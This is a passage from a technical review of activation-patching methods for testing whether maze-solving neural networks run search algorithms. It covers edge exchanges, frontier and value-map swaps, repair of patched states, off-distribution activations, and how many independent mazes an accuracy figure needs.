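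Good results on edge exchanges may not carry over to other changes in layout. After Dong and Qin trained networks to ignore harmless attachments, the networks' response rate to attachments that did change the answer fell from 97.6% to 66.0–79.0%, while their response rate to edge exchanges stayed near 99.5%.

### Adding and removing connections in a transformer

The closest published experiment to a wall swap edits a network's internal representation of individual maze connections. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read a maze as text and write the route. The text lists the open passages in random order, each as a pair of coordinates followed by a semicolon. The two models they studied, Stan and Terry, each have about 19 million parameters and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. They differ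 mainly in how they represent the order of the text.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather the two coordinates of a connection at the semicolon after it. To find out how the models store this, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They first looked for the features of a connection by comparing mazes with and without it. This worked for only some connections, partly because adding or removing a connection can also change the route and the features that represent it. They then trained decision trees to predict each connection from the features, using 10,000 examples per connection. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan combines a feature for the particular connection with a general one.

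To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 examples, checking whether the model then acted as if the maze had changed. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. They suggest that the models may rely more on a connection's presence than on its absence.

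The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. All of Stan's removals failed, but only because the removal examples listed more connections than Stan had seen in training, and Stan can't handle longer lists. That leaves only Terry's results for comparing removals with additions. The additions were also much stronger edits. A 5×5 maze has 24 connections, so each addition set the feature to its maximum in about 24 places, although it is normally active in one. A removal erased the feature from that one place and left the two coordinates in the text, where later layers could perhaps still use them.

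Setting a feature to zero may not produce the state the network would have without the connection, either. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compares deleting an edge from the graph in a graph network with silencing the message the edge carries, and shows that the outputs can differ. Suppose a node averages two messages, 2 and 4. Deleting the second edge gives an average of 2, but replacing its message with zero gives 1.

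An edge exchange would avoid several of these problems. Both mazes list the same number of connections, so Stan's input would not get longer. If the researcher puts b-e in the source list where e-f is in the base list, the texts differ in only one entry. Copying the activations at that entry's semicolon then replaces one connection with the other, using values the model actually produces.

### Using each pair in both directions

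Each pair can be used twice, the second time with base and source swapped. If the activations store the maze's connections rather than a value map, patching in either direction has to add one connection and remove another. The start position determines whether the test measures the addition or the removal.

If patching a network always adds connections successfully but never removes them, the result depends on the direction of the patch. Copying the edited maze's connections into the original, starting at b, leaves both b-e and e-f open. The network's shortest route from b then goes down, as it would after a complete exchange, so the patch counts as a success. With base and source swapped, the route should go right after a complete exchange, but b-e is still open and the network goes down, so the patch fails. Averaging both directions would give 50%, hiding a perfect score in one and zero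 in the other.

At f, the results are reversed. At c, opening one passage without closing the other leaves two routes of equal length, so consistent success there requires both changes to work. Researchers should therefore report the two directions separately and record, for each start, whether the expected move depends on the opened passage, the closed one or both.

A search for later work found no study that repeats the comparison between adding and removing connections in mazes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, edit graph connections in both directions, using prompts that list each connection as present or absent. They reverse the sign of the effect for removals so that both directions count towards the same measure of the intended change. This suits their question of how the effect depends on the task, but it does not test for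 an asymmetry. Their prompts also state absences in words, whereas Stan's and Terry's lists omit closed passages, so an asymmetry caused by missing entries might not appear in their setup.

*World Modeling in Transformers* has some indirect evidence from taxi edits that subtract one intersection's vector and add another's. With both at strength 1, the edit succeeded in 76.5% of 200 scenes. Tripling only the added vector barely changed the rate (77.5%), while tripling only the subtracted one lowered it to 49.0%, so too much subtraction did more damage than too much addition. But these vectors represent places rather than passages, and every test combined subtraction with addition.

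## When a transplanted frontier or value map still has a meaning

Even if both mazes in a pair are ordinary, the swap can create a state that no search would reach. The hypothesised algorithm may then have no sensible answer, or its answer may look the same as a broken network's output.

### Fitting the frontier to the rest of the search

In the plus-shaped maze, let the base start at W2 with its goal at S2, and let the source start at S2 with its goal at E2. After three expansions, breadth-first search holds the following:

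| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | N1, E1, S1 | N1, E1, W1 |
| Visited set | W2, W1, J | S2, S1, J |
| Parent of J | W1 | S1 |

If only the base's frontier is replaced, the search holds N1, E1 and W1, with J already visited. It could discover S1 only from J, and it never expands J twice. It therefore works through the northern and eastern arms, runs out of cells and finds no path, although the way to S2 is open. The counterfactual answer is then "no path", but a network trained only on solvable mazes has no agreed output for it, so a researcher can't tell a successful swap from a broken network.

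Moving the base's goal to N2 doesn't help. N1 is in both frontiers, so the search finds N2 on its next expansion and follows the base's own pointers back to W2. A loop-free maze has only one route to the base's goal, so replacing only the frontier can delay the search or stop it from finding that route, but can't produce a different one. Testing the frontier by itself therefore requires either a maze with loops or a model that also outputs the order of its search, such as one that writes out A* traces.

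The other option is to swap the frontier, visited set and parent pointers together:

| Replaced in the base | Base goal S2 | Base goal N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | East, east, south, south | East, east, north, north |
| Frontier only | No path | East, east, north, north |
| Frontier, visited set and parent pointers | No path | North four times, starting from S2 |

With the goal at N2, the complete swap gives a route that belongs to neither maze, because the search continues as if it had begun at the source's start, S2, but heads for the base's goal. A network that outputs moves one by one would try to go north from W2, into a wall, and this first move would also match the source's own. This pair therefore suits a network that draws the whole route.

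With the goal at S2, even the complete swap fails. S2 was the source's start, so it is already in the visited set and the search never discovers it again. (A program that only asks whether the goal has a place in the visited set would return a route of length zero.)

A check before the network runs detects these cases. After the swap, the goal must be unvisited, and every open neighbour of a visited cell must be in either the visited set or the frontier. Any route from a visited cell to the goal then leaves the visited set through a frontier cell, so the search can still reach the goal. The frontier-only swap fails this check at S1. If the two mazes have different walls, a complete swap can also fail, because a cell visited in the source may have an extra exit in the base.

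In A*, each frontier cell also has a priority. Suppose both runs start at J, with the base's goal at N2 and the source's at E2. If the source's priorities replace the base's after one expansion, the base run expands E1 next. It then adds E2 with a priority calculated from the base's goal, 2 + 4 = 6. The remaining cells have a priority of 4, so the search returns to them and finds N2. The swap causes some wasted expansions but doesn't change the route.

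A value map has to match fewer other pieces of state than a frontier does, but it still has to match the goal. Suppose the base's goal is at N2 and the algorithm follows a value map computed for a goal at E2. It walks to E2, where the value is 0. If its rule is to stop at value 0, it stays there. If it stops only at the real goal, it alternates between E1 and E2 forever. The hypothesis therefore has to include the stopping rule before anyone can score a whole route.

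### Updates that erase the patch

So far the map has stayed as the researcher left it. An algorithm that is still updating its map will repair it. Let the base run start at J with its goal at N2, and swap in the finished map for E2. The algorithm holds N2 at 0 and updates all other cells at once, as before:

| Updates since the swap | N1 | E1 | E2 | Best move at J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | East |
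| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Tie between north and east |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | North |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | North |

After three updates, the map is identical to the base's again. If the swap also overwrites the 0 at N2, and the algorithm restores it only during the next update, the moves are east, east, north, with no tie.

The repair spreads outward from the goal at a speed of one cell per update. To prove this, write $d(c)$ for the true distance from cell $c$ to the base's goal and $V_k(c)$ for its value after $k$ updates. Assume that the swapped map has no negative values and that the goal stays at 0. The claim is that after $k$ updates

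$$V_k(c) = d(c) \;\text{ if } d(c) \le k, \qquad V_k(c) \ge k \;\text{ if } d(c) > k.$$

This holds at $k=0$, because the goal has the value 0 and nothing is negative. Suppose it holds after $k$ updates, and consider the next one:

- If $c$ is at a distance $m$ of at least 1 and at most $k+1$, one neighbour is at distance $m-1$ and already has its correct value. No other neighbour has a lower value, since each is either correct, and so at least $m-1$, or at least $k$. The update gives $c$ the value $m$, which is correct.
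- If $c$ is further away than $k+1$, all its neighbours are further away than $k$, so their values are at least $k$. The update gives $c$ a value of at least $k+1$.

A cell's value and best move are therefore both correct once the number of updates equals the cell's distance to the goal. The best move is correct because by then every neighbour that leads away from the goal has a value above $d(c)-1$. J is two steps from N2, so its best move is correct after two updates.

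For a discounted value, the usual result is a bound on the error. Let the goal have the value 1 and every other cell $\gamma$ times the highest value among its neighbours. The highest of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them, so each update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$:

$$\max_c |V_k(c) - V^*(c)| \;\le\; \gamma^k \max_c |V_0(c) - V^*(c)|.$$

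Here $V^*$ is the correct map. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, the factor is about 0.35, so up to 35% of the original error may remain after ten updates. A much smaller error could reverse the move at a cell ten steps from the goal, where the correct values of the neighbours on either side are 0.387 and 0.314. The bound is a worst case, though. If all the swapped values lie between 0 and 1, the exact argument above also applies, because each value is $\gamma$ to the power of some non-negative distance.

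So the prediction has to include when the network moves, as in "the network should go east if it moves before the next update". We get the counterfactual answer by running the algorithm for exactly as many updates as the network has left before it moves.

Counting the updates in a real network is hard. DT-Net, the maze network whose output closely matches dead-end filling, comes from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). Each iteration of DT-Net applies the same five convolutional layers. With 3×3 filters, each layer can carry information one pixel further, and a square of the maze is about two pixels wide. One iteration could therefore perform up to two updates of a value map, but it may perform far fewer.

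The same paper describes a direct test of whether a transplanted state survives. The experimenters ran networks on 13×13 mazes for 50 iterations, then replaced all their features with those from 50 iterations on a different maze. Some of the networks had *recall*, meaning they receive the maze image again at every iteration. Some were also trained with a new loss that rewards progress from a partly finished state.

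| Network | Solved without swap | Solved after swap | Mean iterations without swap | Mean iterations after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 87% | 0% | 27.7 | – |
| No recall, new loss | 95% | 0% | 16.9 | – |
| Recall | 100% | 97% | 23.5 | 33.9 |
| Recall, new loss | 100% | 100% | 22.1 | 28.8 |

The 0% is expected because a network without recall has no further access to the first maze. The swap therefore replaces the whole layer, and the run continues as a run on the other maze. With recall, the networks almost always returned to the solution of the maze they were still receiving as input, so the swap had almost no effect on the final output.

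The network with recall and the new loss needed 28.8 iterations to recover from another maze's features, but only 22.5 when the experimenters set its features to zero. Recovering from the other maze's features presumably took longer because the network first had to undo them. When the experimenters instead left the features alone and moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, the networks with recall corrected themselves within very few iterations.

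This recovery is also evidence against DT-Net simply doing dead-end filling. Textbook dead-end filling only closes cells. In the plus-shaped maze with its start at W2 and goal at N2, it closes the eastern and southern arms. If it receives the closed cells from a run between S2 and E2, where the western and northern arms are closed, it cannot reopen them, so the route stays blocked. A network that recovers from another maze's state must have some way to reopen cells, even if its final answers almost always agree with dead-end filling.

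Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of swap into a measurement in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network *path independent* if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing $x$ with $(x+1)/2$ is path independent because every starting number leads to 1, while repeatedly adding 1 is not. An update that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor guarantees path independence. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, but often learn to be path independent anyway.

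Their *asymptotic alignment score* takes two inputs, A and B, and runs the network on each until it settles, at states $z_A$ and $z_B$. It then exchanges the two states, runs the network on each input until it settles again, at $z_A'$ and $z_B'$, and compares directions:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(z_A', z_A) + \cos(z_B', z_B)\right].$$

A score of 1 means that both states went back to where they were, so the patch left no lasting effect. Anil and colleagues found that a high score goes with good accuracy on problems harder than those in training. In a task on strings of bits, training methods that promote path independence improved accuracy on harder problems, and penalizing it lowered accuracy. This is a problem for swapping search state, because the networks that handle large mazes best, and so look most like they run a real algorithm, are probably also the ones that erase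 a patch most thoroughly.

A researcher can compute this score first, since it needs no hypothesis about the algorithm. If the score is high, they can either read the output soon after the swap or repeat the patch at every iteration, as Bush and colleagues did with their vectors in Sokoban. Repeating the patch changes the prediction, because the researcher must then also overwrite the algorithm's map after every update.

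Some networks never settle on a fixed state. Knutson and colleagues followed DT-Net's state for 400 iterations after the first 3,000 and found cases where it alternated between two points, or between two loops, while the answer stayed correct. PI-Net, which they took from Anil and colleagues' paper, consistently settled on one point. For a network like DT-Net, copying a state from an even-numbered iteration into an odd-numbered one could mix two phases of the cycle. A control that copies the base's own state from one iteration earlier would show whether this matters.

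### Lining up positions

A patch also has to put each value at the position where the network uses it. This is fairly easy in the maze networks from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, because every layer keeps the height and width of the image. The features form a stack of 128 grids with one position per pixel. A 201×201 maze has a 408×408 image, with a 2×2 block of pixels for each square and a narrow border. Replacing the state of one square means copying four positions in all 128 grids, or 512 numbers.

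If the source maze is smaller than the base, their grids have different shapes, so the researcher has to choose how to place one inside the other, and no placement is neutral. Aligning the top left corners, for example, keeps the coordinates but changes the distances to the right and bottom edges. These networks can detect an edge because their layers pad the image with an extra row or column there.

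The network that steers a mouse to cheese always takes an image of the same size, so activations can be copied between mazes without an error message. But small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so a map from a small maze would be shifted by several squares when copied into a large one. Using mazes with equal size and padding avoids this. The layer that Mini and colleagues patched is also coarser than a 25×25 maze. It has only 16 positions across, so one activation can cover parts of two squares, such as a wall and the passage beside it.

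Transformers that read a maze as text have no grid to align. The models that Spies and colleagues studied receive the open passages as a list in random order. Suppose the base's list begins "a-b; b-c; c-f;" and the source's begins "c-f; a-b; b-c;". Both lists describe the same maze, so a correct swap would change nothing. But copying the activations from the source's first semicolon to the base's replaces a-b with a second c-f. Writing both lists in the same order prevents this.

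The order also determines where a value map could be. Partway through the list, a transformer that reads from left to right has seen only part of the maze, so no activation there can hold a finished map. A finished map could only be at a later position, such as the one where the model is about to write its first move. If one list is longer than the other, that position has a different number in each prompt, and copying by number takes the activation from the wrong place.

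Once the model starts writing its route, the researcher can match base and source positions by move number or by maze cell. The fourth move of each route comes at the same place in the text but usually at a different place in the maze. Matching by move number suits a hypothesis about a stored list of moves. If the hypothesis is about a value that belongs to a cell, the researcher should match the points where both routes are in that cell.

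### Activations the network never produces

Even a patch that fits the algorithm and is applied in the right place can produce a combination of activations that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that patching normally does this. In its simplest example, the natural values of two activations all lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Combining the first activation from one with the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. Patching is certain to avoid this problem only if the natural values fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that the activations vary independently.

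A value map can lose its meaning when only part of it is transplanted. In the plus-shaped maze, copying only the eastern arm of the map for E2 into the map for N2 produces a map with a 0 at both N2 and E2, which no single goal position can produce.

Grant and colleagues also measured this for three common methods of intervening on a network. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They describe two kinds of harmless departure, and don't conclude that results from these methods are wrong.

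Some changes have no effect because the next layer cancels them out. If that layer computes $x - y$ and $2x - 2y$, adding 1 to both $x$ and $y$ changes nothing that follows. Other changes don't affect the network's decision because they don't cross a decision boundary. If the later layers of a maze network only check which neighbour has the lowest value, the values 7.3 and 2.1 lead to the same move as 3 and 1, even if the network never produces 7.3 next to 2.1.

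The harmful departures activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that puts an input in class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first unit or the second, and natural inputs of class B activate none. They then added the average difference between the classes to the two possible class B states, and the circuit classified both as A. In one of the two, however, the intervention produced this predicted answer by activating only the third unit, which no natural input activates.

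As a check, they moved this altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, and the circuit no longer put it in class A. This check is harsher than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two natural class A states, and any state moved there would fail. The example also shows that averages can be unreliable. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying activations from one real run.

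A patch can also have an effect that appears only when the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered state gives the expected class A when another signal is below 0.75, but a third class, C, when that signal is between 0.75 and 1, even though the signal alone would not produce C in that range. In a maze, a patch might give the right first move and then cause strange behaviour ten squares later, so there is reason to let the network finish its route even when only the first move counts.

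How much this matters depends on the claim. In slides for ICLR 2026, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway. If copying certain channels makes the mouse turn east through units that are normally silent, those channels can steer the mouse, but the result is weak evidence of how it normally chooses a direction.

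Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn what to copy. One such method, distributed alignment search, trains a change of coordinates so that a variable takes up a few directions in the activations, and then swaps only those. Its training rewards the correct counterfactual answer. They add a *counterfactual latent loss*, which also rewards activations that look natural:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}.$$

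Here $\hat{h}$ is the activation vector after the swap, and $h_{CL}$ is the average activation vector over natural runs in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$ is the original loss, and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new one.

With a small $\epsilon$, the new loss brought a language model's altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss restricted to the relevant directions reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also transferred better to classes not seen in training. These are simple settings. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

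When the researcher swaps the value map between two runs on the same maze layout, the natural counterpart for the loss is easy to produce by running the network on the base maze with the goal moved to the source's position. After a frontier-only swap like the one at the beginning of this section, the loss has no natural states to average, because no search ever holds that frontier together with that visited set. A swap that doesn't fit the algorithm will therefore usually also put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach.

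A researcher who copies a fixed set of channels can't use the loss, because there is nothing to train. They can still follow two of Grant and colleagues' other suggestions by reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones and counting the units that the patch activates but that are silent in all normal runs.

### Frontier patterns in control models

Swaps can go wrong in many ways, but looking for the frontier directly is also risky. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows why by re-examining Coconut, the type of graph-solving model from *Reasoning by Superposition* that passes vectors back into itself for several steps. The evidence for breadth-first search was a pattern in these steps. After one step, the model's probability seemed to spread over several nodes next to the starting node. With each further step, it seemed to reach one level deeper and concentrate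 on the nodes that lead to the target.

The researchers trained two control models based on GPT-2, each of which changes one part of Coconut's recipe. One has the same training schedule, which gradually replaces written steps, but receives fixed learned tokens at the points where Coconut receives its own activations. The other keeps the feedback but has a disturbed schedule, with 30% of its training updates drawn from the wrong stage. After each step, they read off the model's probabilities for the nodes at the corresponding depth. These are the shares of graphs in which the most probable node was a correct one:

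| Steps | Coconut | No feedback | Disturbed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

The model without feedback shows the supposed sign of a search at least as clearly as Coconut does. The model with feedback and a disturbed schedule shows the reverse, with its best result at the start. The pattern seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback that was supposed to carry the search. The last row covers only 182 graphs, because few are that deep, but the differences are too large for this to matter much. In a second set of models, based on Llama-3.2-1B, the model without feedback again matched Coconut, but the disturbed schedule no longer reversed the pattern.

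The steps were also almost unnecessary. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the GPT-2 version of Coconut on these graphs from 98.0% to 97.8%. The steps can still affect the answers, since strongly amplifying certain directions within them changed the model's answers more often than amplifying random directions did, and another part of the model may take over when the steps are missing. Even so, a frontier that the model can do without is poor evidence of how it finds its answers.

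The same mistake is easy to make with a recurrent maze network. Its convolutional layers pass information a few pixels further at every iteration, so its activations could form a ring spreading out from the start even if the network performs no search. A real search frontier follows the open passages. A cell just across a wall from the start, but twenty steps away by the open route, should therefore become active late if the ring is a frontier and early if the ring is only information spreading through the layers.

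## How many different mazes an accuracy figure needs

One maze with a well-placed wall can help distinguish a frontier from a spreading ring, but it can't show how often the result holds. That takes many different mazes, and even a large number of pairs can all come from one maze. A 25×25 Procgen maze has 169 rooms. If any room can hold the goal, a single layout gives 169 × 168 = 28,392 ordered pairs of different base and source goals. An accuracy figure over all of them would look precise to a fraction of a percentage point, but it would describe only that layout.

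### Pairs from the same layout

Pairs that share a layout tend to succeed or fail together. If the network handles one long corridor badly, every pair whose route uses that corridor may fail. Suppose a test has $n$ pairs, $m$ from each layout. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $\rho$ the correlation between two results from the same layout. The results are unrelated when $\rho$ is 0, and all pairs from a layout give the same result when it is 1.

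The number of successes in one layout then has the variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

There are $n/m$ layouts. Adding up their variances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

With independent pairs it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the test is worth only as many independent pairs as the *effective sample size*:

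$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Each of Bush and colleagues' sets of 200 Sokoban levels came from 25 designs in eight versions, so $n=200$ and $m=8$. Nobody has published $\rho$ for these levels. The table shows how much it matters for the 80.6% success rate on Box-Shortcut levels at layer 3:

| $\rho$ | Effective number of levels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
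| 0.1 | 118 | ±7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 44 | ±11.6 points |
| 1 | 25 | ±15.5 points |

The published figure of ±2.4 points is the spread between five trained probes, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 25 designs. The main conclusion still holds, because random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of these levels.

The formula reduces the effective sample size much more when there is only one layout. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the 28,392 pairs of goals count as about 100 independent pairs, and if it is 0.1, they count as about ten. Adding more pairs hardly helps, because one layout can never count as more than $1/\rho$ independent pairs. A researcher with one layout also can't estimate $\rho$, because that requires comparing layouts.

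A high correlation is realistic. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) study whether language models that accept images can use the spatial facts they report. In one test, a probe correctly read an intermediate count from Qwen3.5-4B's activations for 22 of 32 sequences, two from each of 16 scenes. If the 32 results were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 53% to 85%. The published interval runs from 44% to 88%, almost as wide as 16 independent results would give. This implies a $\rho$ above 0.8, so the second sequence from each scene added very little precision.

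In practice, a researcher can compute one accuracy per layout and see how much these vary, without needing $\rho$. Another option is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole layouts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs of each layout together, and recomputes the accuracy each time.

Near-copies of a layout should also stay together, including its rotations, versions that differ by an edge exchange, and the same pair with base and source reversed. For example, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses 100 test pairs for each language task in its illustrations, made up of 50 pairs and their reversals.

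Choosing donors at random creates a less obvious overlap between pairs. Twenty mazes give 380 ordered pairs, but each maze appears in 38 of them, and one odd source can distort the results of every pair that uses it. The simplest solution is to use each maze in only one pair, which is practical because mazes are very easy to generate. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, 300 patched runs on 30 layouts give only as much information as 81 independent pairs, compared with 300 if each run has its own layout.

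### When every pair succeeds

A perfect score leaves no variation from which to estimate a margin of error, but the number of layouts still limits what it means. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failure in $k$ independent layouts is $(1-f)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

| Layouts without a failure | The failure rate may still be |
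|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures assume one pair per layout. With several pairs per layout, the bound applies to the share of layouts in which at least one tested pair fails. The bound also assumes that the layouts are a random sample. Twenty-five hand-drawn levels reflect what their designer tends to draw, so the 11% bound wouldn't apply to ordinary levels.

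The same calculation applies when nothing succeeds. Zhang and Lu ran an interchange intervention on Qwen3.5-9B with prompts about a register, a stored number that changes twice. In their example, both registers start at 10. The base prompt sets its register to 2 and then adds 3, giving 5. The source prompt adds 2 and then subtracts 1, giving 12 and then 11. If the patch carries over the intermediate value of 12, the model should answer the base prompt with 12 + 3 = 15, which is neither prompt's unpatched answer.

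Zhang and Lu patched one token's activations at a time in 16 pairs, at eight layers and three positions in the text, for a total of 384 runs. None produced the predicted answer. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could be at most 0.8%. But the runs reuse the same 16 pairs, and Zhang and Lu warn that they are "not 384 independent problems". Each layer and position had only 16 trials, so the success rate there could be as high as 17%. The pairs also come from only ten families of programs. If the pairs in a family behave alike, the rate could be as high as 26%.

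A bootstrap can't show the uncertainty here, because resampling a list of zeros only produces more zeros. The interval runs from 0% to 0%, and Zhang and Lu caution against reading it as certainty. Zero out of 16 is still strong evidence against the hypothesis they tested, under which the patch would succeed almost every time, but it is much weaker evidence that such a patch never works. These prompts also contain no scene or maze, although the rest of the study is about scenes.

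### Pairs on which nothing should change

A patch with no effect succeeds on every pair whose counterfactual answer is the one the network already gives to the base. Let $c$ be the share of such pairs, $s$ the accuracy on them, and $x$ the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is

$$a = c\,s + (1-c)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a - c\,s}{1-c}.$$

Suppose 60% of the pairs have the same answer before and after the swap, and the overall accuracy is 70%. If the network gets all the unchanged pairs right, its accuracy on the changed pairs is $x = (0.7-0.6)/0.4 = 0.25$, so the patch works on only a quarter of the pairs that test it. If the patch disturbs one in ten of the unchanged pairs, $x$ is 0.4. The overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a researcher should report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged pairs.

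Zhang and Lu's results show how misleading the combined figure can be. In an experiment on scenes, they copied activations from a run that the model had answered correctly. At one layer, 10 of 26 patched answers matched the source's answer, but nine of those ten had matched before the patch. In the register experiment, patches from random sources gave their predicted answer in 16 of 112 runs, but only one of the 112 answers differed from the unpatched one, so at least 15 of the 16 successes required no change.

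When a paper doesn't report the unchanged pairs, readers can estimate this floor from the score of a random patch. Muratore and Mathis tested subspaces, which are small sets of directions in the activations, on multiple-choice questions. For the variable that records the position of the correct option, a random subspace scored 33% in all three models, both on average across layers and at the best layer. Much of that score probably comes from pairs that need no change. With a floor of one third, an accuracy of 90% means 85% on the pairs that need a change.

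The correction also increases the number of mazes needed. If 60% of pairs don't test the patch, the researcher has to generate about 750 layouts to end up with 300 that do.

The unchanged pairs can still show whether a patch causes damage. Zhang and Lu asked the patched model about facts that the intervention should have left alone, and none of the 14 answers got worse. This met their requirement of at most 10% damage. But the 14 cases came from only ten scenes, and zero failures in ten scenes is compatible with damage in 26% of scenes. As Zhang and Lu point out, the patch hadn't repaired any wrong answers either, so the lack of damage doesn't show that it was selective.

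Researchers often discard pairs that the unpatched network gets wrong, which also changes what the accuracy describes. The mouse has a success rate of 71.4%, so keeping only random pairs in which it solves both mazes removes about half of them. The effect on the score may be modest. On 589 pairs of science questions, Muratore and Mathis's method made the language model Gemma-2-2B give the source's answer 94.8% of the time. For the 111 pairs whose source question the model had answered wrongly, the figure was 85.9%. Dropping those pairs would have raised the overall figure to about 97%.

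### Accuracy by kind of maze

Even a corrected accuracy can hide a group of mazes on which the hypothesis fails. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of the pairs have short routes and an accuracy of 95%, and the other 10% have long routes and an accuracy of 45%. The overall figure is 90%, and a reader would never suspect that the patch fails on most long routes. These four variables are a reasonable minimum for dividing maze pairs into groups, or *strata*:

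| Variable | How to measure it | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Steps from the base's start to its goal | The network may not have enough layers or iterations for a long route |
| Junctions | Choices along the predicted route | A corridor leaves only one way to go, so it doesn't test the plan |
| Goal distance | Steps between the base's goal and the source's | Two nearby goals give the same best move in most of the maze |
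| Edit type | Moved goal, moved start, opened passage or closed passage | Each edit changes a different part of the search state |

The effects of path length and junction count are easy to confuse because longer routes usually have more junctions. If a patched network takes the predicted turn at 90% of junctions, independently each time, it completes 59% of routes with five junctions and 35% of routes with ten. Lower accuracy on long routes may therefore reflect accumulated small errors rather than a length at which the mechanism stops working. Comparing routes of equal length but with different numbers of junctions would help separate the two effects.

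Base and source may need separate strata. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with letter-labelled options, then changed some labels to digits. With a digit-labelled question as the source, the patch moved the base's answer to the right position in 92.4–95.8% of pairs. With a digit-labelled question as the base, it did so in only 45.3–49.3%, although the model answered 95.0% of such questions correctly without a patch. Averaging the two results would give about 70%, which is far from both. The same could happen with mazes if, for example, the source comes from a familiar generator and the base from an unfamiliar one.

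Random mazes may contain few long routes, so a researcher may want to draw equal numbers from each stratum. To calculate overall accuracy, the researcher then needs to weight each stratum's accuracy by its share of ordinary mazes. In the example above, equal numbers of short and long routes would give 70% without weighting and the original 90% with it.

Dividing each of the four variables into three ranges gives 81 strata. Showing that the failure rate is at most 5% in every stratum would take at least 59 layouts per stratum, or 4,779 in total, even with no failures. Reporting one variable at a time is more realistic. With 300 layouts in three equal groups, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. The researcher should also fix the ranges before running the patches, because a division chosen afterwards can usually make one group look exceptional.

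### Varied sources and careful pairing

A researcher with limited time can either choose each maze's partner carefully or generate more mazes and pair them at random. An experiment by Muratore and Mathis suggests that variety matters more than careful pairing, at least when the pairs are used to train a subspace. They trained subspaces at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B to carry the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The *MIB* benchmark provides a fixed list of pairs, with the answer the patched model should produce for each.

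They first kept the list's bases and sources but shuffled how they were paired. When the training target was the model's own answer to the source question, accuracy fell from 89.94% to 89.87%. When the target was the benchmark's correct answer, it fell from 91.40% to 90.06%.

They then drew the sources only from the 108 prompts already used as bases, instead of from the list's separate sources. With the model's own answers as the target, this lowered accuracy by a further 5.63 points, to 84.24%. Drawing at random from all 383 suitable prompts raised it to 90.84%, close to the best result with the benchmark's own pairs and answers. Repeated runs differed by about 0.9 points, so noise explains the loss of 0.07 points but not the loss of 5.63.

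This result comes from one task, one model and one layer, averaged over three random seeds. It concerns how to train a subspace, which was tested on the benchmark's own pairs. Random pairs could be good for training and still make a poor test, because a useless patch can succeed on many of them. Nobody has repeated the experiment on mazes. The range of sources might matter even more there, since layouts differ in many more ways than four-choice questions, but that is a guess.

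### Finding the mazes on which a hypothesis holds

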